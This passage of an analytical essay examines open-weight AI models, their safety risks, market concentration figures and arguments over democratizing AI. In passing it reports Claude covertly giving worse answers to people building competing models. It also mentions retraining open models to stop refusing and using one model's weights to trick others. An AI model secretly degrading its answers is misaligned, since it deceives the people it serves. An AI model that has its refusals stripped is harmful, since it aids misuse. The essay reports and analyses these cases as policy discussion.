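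The letter also contains the best reply to Widder and colleagues. Customers don't want to be locked in to a single provider, and open weights allow them to switch. That option can limit a supplier's power even if nobody leaves. Suppose a company could run an open model for $7,000 a month, after spending $60,000 on the move. Spread over two years, the move costs $2,500 a month, so the company has a reason to leave once its current supplier charges more than $9,500 a month. If the supplier's model is better by an amount worth $5,000 a month to the company, that limit rises to $14,500.

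The right to leave is therefore worth most for ordinary work that open models do well, and less at the frontier. Cornelißen gives figures from October 2026 for a programming test called FrontierCode 2.0, on which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the best open model listed scored about 20%. A customer who needs the stronger performance can choose among several closed developers but can't yet switch to an open model.

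A 2026 order from the American government showed why customers might want this right for reasons other than price. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The department lifted it on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

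Anthropic's customers could still use its older models, but they couldn't use its best ones for 18 days. A model on their own computers would have kept working. Open weights give less protection against a customer's own government. In July 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026)). Sanctions wouldn't delete existing copies, but they could make it illegal for American companies to use them.

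Widder and colleagues are right that releasing weights doesn't give anyone chips. A company that leaves OpenAI for an open model will probably still run it on Nvidia's hardware, but it no longer depends on one model developer and can usually choose between several clouds. Open weights can therefore reduce a model developer's power over its customers without making the chip market less concentrated.

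### The safety objection

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can undo a release. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, close accounts and add safeguards when it discovers a problem. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument in a statement the company published in July 2026. Microsoft and its co-signatories also acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

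Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps less when the weights are public. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. Someone who made 30 such requests would still get about one answer on average. A more determined person could train the model to stop refusing altogether. OpenAI warned of this when it released gpt-oss, and said it would be unable to revoke access.

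Some of the harm is already familiar, such as fake intimate images of people who didn't consent to them. The OECD's *AI openness* also warns that people can use one model's weights to find ways of tricking other models. A release can therefore create risks for other developers.

The open letter argues that defenders need powerful models too, because attackers will have them anyway. In a test on real open-source programs, Large 4 scored 79% at finding, reproducing and repairing a type of security flaw. The same ability could help a company repair its own software or help a criminal find a way into software that nobody has repaired yet. The outcome depends partly on how quickly defenders install repairs, which may take a hospital much longer than a technology company.

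Amodei thinks attackers could have a much larger advantage in biology than in computer security. A sufficiently capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This is a prediction about future models, but it is a good reason to treat the two dangers separately, because giving defenders the same AI as attackers could work well in computer security and fail in biology.

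Because a release is permanent, waiting is also worth more than it is for a closed model. Delaying a harmless model by three weeks only deprives people of three weeks of use, while a developer that releases a dangerous one too early can't correct the mistake. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral first offered Large 4 only through an API, and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and governments before publishing the weights. Such a delay gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still fix them, though three weeks is a short time to look for rare ones.

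### Judging risk against what is already available

Supporters of open weights often reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. If people can already get similar help from a search engine or another open model, one more model may add very little risk. The same release could have been much more dangerous two years earlier.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss. It imitated an attacker by training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model still didn't reach the company's threshold for "high" capability in either field. OpenAI then compared the biology version with existing open models and found that on most tests at least one of them nearly matched it. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*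 names two of these open models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

This is better evidence than a test of the original model, because attackers can modify weights too. The comparison was also fairly cautious, since OpenAI gave extra training to its own model but not to the others. But the company was judging its own product, and it could test only the methods it knew about in 2025, while people who have the weights can keep trying new ones.

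Small marginal risks can also add up to an unacceptable total, which the OECD compares to slowly boiling a frog. Suppose a government allows any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After 14 releases, the permitted danger could nearly double (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98) without any release breaking the rule. A fixed limit prevents this. OpenAI's "high" threshold was such a limit, though OpenAI was free to change it.

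The marginal risk argument is therefore strong for a model much less capable than others people can already download. It is much weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because people have no comparable model to download instead. Closed models may have the same ability, but their developers can still watch for misuse, so their existence doesn't make the open release harmless.

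### Who decides who gets access

Keeping weights private creates a different danger because it lets a few companies decide who can use the most powerful AI and for what. Restrictions on models such as Anthropic's Mythos may keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but they also exclude universities, small companies and most of the world's governments unless Anthropic approves them.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes Anthropic's safeguards against people who use Claude to develop competing models. Claude could give these people worse answers without telling them, until researchers protested and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski mainly objects that Anthropic thought the decision was its own to make. The example also shows that public pressure can influence a company, but only if people find out what it is doing.

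Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't want every model to be open. He proposes a publicly and privately funded "research commons" that would give independent scientists enough compute and access to advanced models to work near the frontier. He accepts that its budget couldn't match those of the largest companies. The commons would spread AI development more widely, but mainly among professional researchers, and it would do little for a small business that wants to run its own model.

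The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. A foreign intelligence service, for example, can probably steal or build what it needs. Restrictions are more likely to stop attackers with less money and skill, which could still prevent a lot of harm because there are far more of them.

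Releasing a model's weights doesn't make the decision to release it democratic either, as the release of Stable Diffusion showed. Testing by an outside body before release would at least give someone other than the developer a say, whether the model is open or closed.

### The dispute of 2026

These arguments became a political dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese model shocked Silicon Valley by performing nearly as well as the best American models. Officials were already considering measures against Chinese developers, which prompted the open letter. Google and OpenAI signed it a few days late, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that hadn't signed.

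Critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

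Amodei instead called for stricter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. That is an exaggeration, at least for the tests, since Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. But chip controls and limits on distillation would make it harder for Chinese developers to produce strong open models, and would also benefit Anthropic commercially.

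The American government's first plan for vetting AI models was to review the cybersecurity risks of leading closed models but not of open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The August article relied on three people familiar with the plan, which the government had not yet published. The review was voluntary, so it could hardly have bound Moonshot even without the exemption, and open models were still less capable than the best American ones. But a test before release is more valuable for an open model, because its developer can't fix it afterwards, and the exemption will be harder to defend if open models catch up.

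Mandatory tests would also have to work across borders. If the United States tested its own models and China did not, anyone, including Americans, could still download an untested Chinese model. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because an engineered pandemic would threaten it too. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if governments apply them at the right points, since developers lose control once they publish the weights.

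Several groups now want American law to protect open models. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a "safe harbor" for open weights, usually meaning legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they reduce the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A law requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections regardless.

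## Whether open models have reduced concentration

Open models account for a substantial share of AI use but very little of the spending. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a report by the American investment firm Menlo Ventures, found that in September 2026 open models accounted for 19% of the tokens businesses used and 4% of their spending on models through APIs. These two figures support different conclusions about concentration, as do the figures for capability, price and downloads.

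### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026 the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on an index combining many tests, then found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. If the best open model on 1 May could match the leader of 1 January, the gap on 1 May was four months.

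The researchers resampled the test results many times to allow for errors in the scores, and used a lenient standard that counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required its estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have stayed fairly close to the frontier but have not been gaining on it.

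The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that closed developers don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

The results that Amazon (2026) published for Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December, partly fit this pattern.

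| Test | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming, public) | 77.9, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.2, Fable 5.2 |
| Amazon's programming tasks (private) | 65.4, Ergo | 85.3, Opus 5.5 |
| Amazon's very long tasks (private) | 20.5, Ergo | 72.6, Fable 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 35.7, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.2, Fable 5.2 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, public) | 89.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 90.8, Opus 5.5 |

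The best open model scores slightly higher than the best closed model on the public programming test but 20 points lower on the private one. Tuning for public tests can't fully explain why the gap varies, because the best closed model scores almost twice as high as the best open one on the science test, which is also public. For a business, the disadvantage of choosing an open model is small for ordinary professional tasks but large for very long tasks that an AI agent must do alone.

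Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about the trend. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, used data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. It estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, which are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore manage tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's two estimates show no sign of the gap closing, so the faster trend may not last.

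Newer estimates cover single skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found open-weight models trailing frontier models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

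A short gap between closed and open models limits how long a closed model's developer can charge for an ability that nobody else offers. But a single good open developer could keep the gap short, so it doesn't measure how many companies are competing or whether customers switch.

### What a lower price is worth

In Amazon's private programming test, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 a task. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that this was a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which would put Opus at about $14. Ergo was also about 3.5 times as fast. But it passed only 65.4% of the tasks, against 85.3% for Opus, and somebody has to deal with the failures. If each failure takes *r* dollars of a programmer's time, the average cost per task is

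Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346*r*

Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147*r*

The two are equal when *r* is about $64. If automatic tests catch a failure and the programmer can fix it in a few minutes, Ergo is much cheaper. If the programmer needs a couple of hours to find the cause, Opus is probably cheaper despite its price.

The one-to-ten ratio also comes from Amazon and applies to one set of tasks. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien reports giving Ergo and Opus the same podcast transcript and asking for titles, a summary and links. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04, or three to five times as much. Opus also returned 32 verified links, while Ergo returned 20. A single run proves little, but this one suggests that the saving depends on the task.

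*美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, cites Menlo's report that, across the market, open models cost businesses an average of about $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70. Businesses bought about four times as many closed tokens as open ones while paying more than five times as much for each. Some may not have looked at the alternatives, but many must think closed models are worth the extra money. As long as they do, cheap open models put only limited pressure on closed ones.

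Open models compete with each other on price. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1.58 a task in Amazon's test, about 12% more than Ergo. A customer satisfied with either can negotiate by threatening to switch suppliers, which is harder for a customer who needs Opus.

### How counting changes the answer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, can give different results for the same market because an open model has a developer and may have many hosts. Suppose two closed developers have 40% and 30% of a market, and one open model has the remaining 30%, which ten hosts share equally. Counted by developer, the index is

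40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400

Each host has 3%, so counted by host it is

40² + 30² + 10 × 3² = 2,590

The market looks as concentrated as one with 2.9 equal-sized firms in the first case and 3.9 in the second. Both scores are well above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Whether to count hosts or developers depends on the kind of power in question. Hosts set the price that customers pay, and a customer can switch hosts without changing models. The developer decides what the model will refuse to do and whether to release a successor, so hosts that compete fiercely on price can still all depend on one company for their next model.

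Real hosts are not always small and independent. If the closed developer with 30% of the market also hosted half of the open model's traffic, it would sell 45% of all AI use, and the index would be

40² + 45² + 5 × 3² = 3,670

This is higher than the count by developer, so an open model can make sales more concentrated if a large company becomes its main host. Google could become such a host, since it develops closed models and runs a large cloud business.

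Licences also affect who can host an open model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven platforms that offered the model on the day of its release, including Groq and Together AI. But under Ergo's licence, a company whose corporate group has revenue above $20 million a year needs Amazon's agreement to host the model for others. Mistral has a similar rule for Large 4. A developer that can choose the hosts keeps some control over competition between them, which makes the count by developer more realistic.

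### What downloads show

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the complete history of Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of all downloads from the site. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, and the study used internal records more precise than the public ones.

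Old models still distorted the figures because automated software keeps downloading some that hardly anybody uses. The main results therefore include only downloads of models that were less than a year old.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply. The release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 seems to have been a turning point, because thousands of people began to make and share their own versions in different artistic styles. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. The share from all companies combined fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

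In 2025 concentration started to rise again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models received about 14% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. China's share of these downloads was 17.1% and the United States' was 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead.

Even after this rise, downloads were far from concentrated. The ten most popular developers had shares ranging from 16.4% down to 2.2%, which implies an index between 460 and 570. But these figures exclude closed models. If open models have 30% of a wider market, and the index among open models is 500, they add only 0.3² × 500 = 45 points to the index for the whole market. In the example with two closed developers, the total would still be 2,545. Having more developers of open models can't offset the concentration among closed ones unless open models take customers from closed models.

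Download counts also combine very different models. In 2025 the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, because a few enormous models pulled up the average. Many of the popular ones sort text or recognise objects in pictures, and are not substitutes for ChatGPT. A download by a hobbyist who tries a model once also counts the same as a download by a host that serves the model to a million people.

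The results also depend on who is credited with a download. The most popular developer of recent models, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models into forms that are easier to run. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credited such downloads to the original developer instead. That method measures who people depend on for new models rather than who helps them use AI.

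### Who uses open models

Tokens measure use better than downloads do, but no public source counts all of them. Several companies run gateways, which pass customers' requests on to many developers' models, and publish figures for their own traffic. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports figures from Vercel, whose customers are mostly software developers. The data company Databricks publishes an index with data from more than 10,000 organisations that use its gateway (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). Blake (2026) reports the index's main result in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

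| Whose use | Open models' share of tokens | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, as estimated by Menlo | 19% in September 2026 | 11% a year before |
| Databricks' gateway | 30.9% in November 2026 | 7.3% in July 2026 |
| Vercel's gateway | 56% in August 2026 | Below half |

All three shares are rising, but their levels are very different. Gateways attract customers who want to compare models and switch between them. A company that has settled on one closed model can buy it directly from the developer, without going through a gateway. Suppose businesses use 1,000 tokens of closed models for every 100 of open ones, and buy 900 of the closed tokens directly. If the rest go through a gateway, it will record an equal split, although open models account for 9% of all use.

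OpenRouter, the gateway behind Akimitsu's low index for frontier models, has similar problems. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its range of models and customers is limited, and it attracts extra traffic for models that people can't easily get through an API elsewhere.

OpenRouter is small compared with the whole market. Menlo reports that AI agents used 130.9 trillion tokens a week there, or 80% of its traffic, which implies a total of about 710 trillion a month. Menlo's estimates for businesses imply about 15,000 trillion a month. OpenRouter's traffic would thus be equivalent to about 5% of business use, and there is no reason to expect it to be representative.

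Heavy users strongly influence any count of tokens. Blake cites a finding that a company's AI users at the 99th percentile spend 281 times as much as the median user. One engineer who moves a team of agents to a cheap open model could outweigh hundreds of colleagues who still ask a closed chatbot a few questions a day. The open share of tokens can therefore grow quickly while most people keep using the same products.

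### Where the money goes

Menlo's report has the most detailed recent figures on business spending. It relies mainly on Morning Consult's September 2026 survey of 400 American decision-makers responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending. Total business spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, and the share that went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%.

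Spending on models through APIs became even more concentrated.

| Developer | Share of API spending in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

The squares of these shares add up to 2,770 for 2025 and 4,067 for 2026. Other developers would add at most 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026. By this measure, the market went from the equivalent of about three and a half firms of equal size to about two and a half, in the same year that open models' share of tokens nearly doubled.

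Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing Anthropic doing well. A survey of 400 people could also overstate a change as large as Google's fall. The figures exclude consumers, many of whom use ChatGPT or Gemini. But Menlo also reports the growth of open models, and a moderate error in the survey wouldn't change the main result. Even if Anthropic's share were ten points lower and Google's ten points higher, the index would be about 3,350, still well above the previous year's.

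The low revenue of open models is largely a result of their low price. With 19% of tokens at $0.13 and 81% at $0.70, their share of spending should be

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

which is what Menlo found. Revenue therefore understates how much customers benefit. Businesses used about 2,900 trillion open tokens a month, and at the average closed price they would have paid about $1.65 billion more for them. The real saving is smaller, because some would have chosen a cheap closed model or simply used less AI.

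Open models have done much more to democratize the use of AI than to spread its profits. Revenue is still the better guide to who will build the next frontier model, because frontier models are expensive to develop. If closed developers receive about 96% of revenue, they can pay for most of the research and chips, while open developers need other funding.

The effect of open models on development is somewhere in between. Anyone with suitable hardware can train an open model further, but in Menlo's survey only 10% of those building with AI did so in 2026, up from 6% in 2025. Of that 10%, 91% relied on outside partners. A licence to modify a model is not much use to a company without the staff to do it, though the company can hire someone other than the original developer.

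### Whether DeepSeek changed the market

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the most commonly cited example of an open model disrupting the industry. It would have reduced concentration if it forced closed developers to cut their prices or took customers from them. Both are plausible, but a fall in prices after the release isn't enough to show that R1 caused it.

Prices were already falling when R1 appeared. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fell 13-fold each year, or about 19% a month and 47% over three months. A developer that halved its price in the three months after R1's release would have stayed close to that trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also competing with each other, and their engineers were finding cheaper ways to run models.

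A better test would compare similar products that R1 affected to different degrees. R1 was a text model, so researchers could, for example, use the price of AI speech recognition as a rough control. If the price of text models fell by 60% in the six months after R1's release and the price of speech recognition fell by 50%, only the 10-point difference could plausibly be due to R1. Even that assumes the two prices would otherwise have fallen at the same rate.

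Average prices can also fall because customers move to cheaper models, even if no developer changes a price. On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token fell by 23.2% in the month when open models first handled most of the tokens. At the business averages of $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, a rise in the open share of tokens from 50% to 56% would reduce the average price by about 8%. Such a shift helps the customers who move, but it doesn't show that closed developers cut prices in response.

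The evidence that DeepSeek took many customers from closed developers is weak. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and contrasts it with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 in 2026, which can do many of the same programming tasks as closed models. This is an exaggeration. R1 was the most downloaded of the models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and some of the people who downloaded it presumably did something useful with it. But downloads alone don't show that these people stopped paying a closed developer.

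OpenAI's behaviour is more direct evidence of influence, since Altman's admission about openness and the release of gpt-oss both came after R1. DeepSeek probably helped make more open models available, but it is much less certain that it also made closed developers less dominant. Their share of business spending grew in the period Menlo measured.

That growth doesn't prove that open models had no effect, because closed developers might have grown even more without them. The cause of open models' rise on Databricks' gateway between July and November 2026 is also unclear. Better open models may have caused it, since Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July. But agents were also using far more tokens, and low prices matter more to customers who need many tokens. Comparing organisations that allow Chinese models with similar ones that forbid them would separate these explanations better.

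In June, an order from the American government led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for 18 days. This was a natural experiment because the order had nothing to do with the price or quality of open models. If Anthropic's customers moved to open models and stayed there, that would be good evidence that open models and Anthropic's are substitutes. Databricks' published figures begin in July, too late to show whether this happened.

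### Dependence on a few developers, mostly Chinese

In Menlo's survey, Chinese models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi had 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, Z.ai's GLM with 11%, Meta's Llama with 7% and Qwen with 3%. The squares of these shares add up to 4,125, so spending on open models was about as concentrated as API spending overall.

The money doesn't necessarily go to China, however. An American company can run Kimi on its own machines or pay an American host to run it. Cursor, for example, used the American host Fireworks when it built a product on a Chinese open model. These customers depend on the Chinese developers mainly for new versions.

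American law is a more immediate risk. The Rundown AI cites reports that the United States may restrict Chinese AI companies. If businesses had lost access to Chinese models in September 2026 and replaced them all with closed ones, open models' share of API spending would have fallen from 4% to less than 0.5%.

Few good American open models were available in the first half of the year. In Epoch AI's figures for May, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. That was slightly less than the score of a small closed model OpenAI had released in January 2025. Chinese developers were thus mainly responsible for the short average gap between open and closed models.

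Meta had released the weights of its Llama models since 2023, but in April 2026 it offered a stronger model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. If Meta had released that model's weights, the best open model would have been about 4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro instead of about 8.

Meta partly changed course six months later. On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open under a licence with commercial restrictions. It kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Alibaba has also released the weights of some Qwen models while offering others only through an API. A company can therefore be known for openness and still withhold the weights of the model that customers want most.

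If every developer stopped releasing weights, existing copies would keep working, but someone who depended on open models would go from four months behind the frontier to 16 months behind after a year. Developers may well stop if they can't make money from open models, which together account for only 4% of API spending.

Some companies have other ways to profit. Amazon can give Ergo away and earn money when customers run it in Amazon's cloud, on chips Amazon designed. Ergo could reduce the power of OpenAI and Anthropic over their customers while increasing concentration in cloud computing, where three companies already have most of the market.

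By December 2026, customers had more choice than in the spring. Meta released Muse Spark Open in mid-October, Mistral released Large 4 later that month, and Amazon followed with Ergo. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, has also released a competitive open model, Inkling 2 Small. These are the open models' scores on Amazon's private programming tasks:

| Model | Developer's country | Tasks passed |
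|---|---|---|
| Ergo | United States | 65.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 58.6% |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 51.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 44.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 39.4% |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 28.1% |

Amazon's choice of tests probably makes Ergo look better than it is. Ergo was the best open model on all three of Amazon's own tests but on only one of the nine public tests in the same comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was best on the other eight. Ergo placed fourth among open models and 32nd overall in an outside ranking of how well models work as agents, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small (EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026)).

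The new models are good enough to make American businesses less dependent on China. In May, a bank that couldn't use Kimi for legal reasons would have had to accept a much weaker open model, but by December it could choose between at least two fairly strong American ones. Moonshot's models are still better on most public tests, and it is too early to tell how many customers will switch. Those who choose Ergo will depend on Amazon for the next version. If they can't run the model themselves, they will also need Amazon, or one of the larger hosts Amazon approves, to run it for them.

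## Public say over AI and a share of its profits

Someone who can choose between Ergo, Kimi and Claude still has no vote on how any of them behaves. Customers can leave, but a company weighs that threat by the money it would lose. A business that spends $1 million a year on a model brings in as much revenue as about 4,000 people who each pay $20 a month. Many people affected by AI aren't customers at all. If an employer uses AI to sort job applications, the applicants can't switch to a different model.

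*What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, compares wider access to AI with a toy laboratory containing uranium that American parents could buy in the 1950s. The paper uses the example to show that wider access isn't always good. The example also shows that access to a technology doesn't bring political control over it, since owning the toy gave a family no say over nuclear policy. Promising to use AI for the social good doesn't give people a say either, because somebody still has to decide what counts as good and who receives it. The paper argues that democracy requires a fair procedure in which people make such decisions as equals.

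### Whether the public should take part in decisions about AI

Some philosophers doubt that more participation is the answer. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to be involved in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He makes five objections:

- The call rests on weak grounds, because AI doesn't create a new need for democratic approval.
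- Participation would duplicate existing ways of governing.
- It takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted, because the public can overlook important problems and create new ones.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that worry its supporters.

The first objection rests on Himmelreich's argument that AI never has a pervasive effect on people's lives by itself, because it is always part of an institution that already had the power. If a welfare office uses AI to look for fraud, for example, the office is what needs to be accountable. The third objection is that better-off people could dominate the process, because the people with most to lose often lack the time, money and contacts to take part.

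Himmelreich still wants AI to be governed democratically, but by improving the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions. That could mean requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and answer to parliament, instead of convening a citizens' panel for every new model.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024), Wielinga and Buijsman reply that people have a claim to be heard even if their involvement doesn't improve the outcome. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated if others can set the conditions of their actions and they can't do the same in return. Search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people see. The companies behind them couldn't exist without their algorithms, so Himmelreich's distinction between the AI and the institution doesn't hold in these cases.

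Existing democratic processes also don't cover some decisions made inside government. Wielinga and Buijsman cite Dutch municipalities where civil servants could develop algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Wielinga and Buijsman also suggest paying participants to reduce the unfair burden on them, and finding other ways to represent people who can't take part.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer. They did think it was fairer when their group could discuss and change the result, although 80% of groups changed nothing. People may value the power to object even if they don't use it. But Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may instead have looked for a better division and found that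 there wasn't one.

Himmelreich's argument is persuasive for a welfare office whose minister can lose an election, but weaker for a chatbot with users all over the world. His objection about the resources required applies in both cases, since nobody could hold a citizens' assembly on every change to a model. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) take a similar middle position in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight common misconceptions in arguments against democratization, but accept that it may have real drawbacks.

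Decisions about AI can combine public and expert judgment. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes mixed procedures, such as asking the public which reasons matter in a difficult case and then letting experts add reasons or veto some. A survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) published in June suggests that such a mixture might be popular. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. But the survey only measured opinions, and no one, including Anthropic, had to act on them.

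### OpenAI's grants for "democratic inputs"

AI companies have also run consultations meant to influence their models. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help set the rules that AI follows.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a project that recruited 500 people to represent the US population and asked them about divisive cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a user who wants advice about an abortion. The institute combined their answers into a "moral graph" that shows the values participants considered wiser than others in a particular situation. A developer could use the graph to train a model, but the trial didn't change ChatGPT, and OpenAI had no obligation to use the results.

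In January 2024 OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to collect public views and build them into its products. OODA Loop says the team grew out of the grants.

### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, went further and trained a model on what the public told them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in enough detail to show who made each decision.

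The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot on Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups. The researchers supplied 21 initial rules, and participants could propose their own after voting on at least 30. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible.

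Polis then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree with it, and multiplied the two:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. Suppose that group A is twice as large as group B:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Kept? |
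|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86% | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | Yes |
| Second | 98% | 62% | 86% | 0.61 | No |

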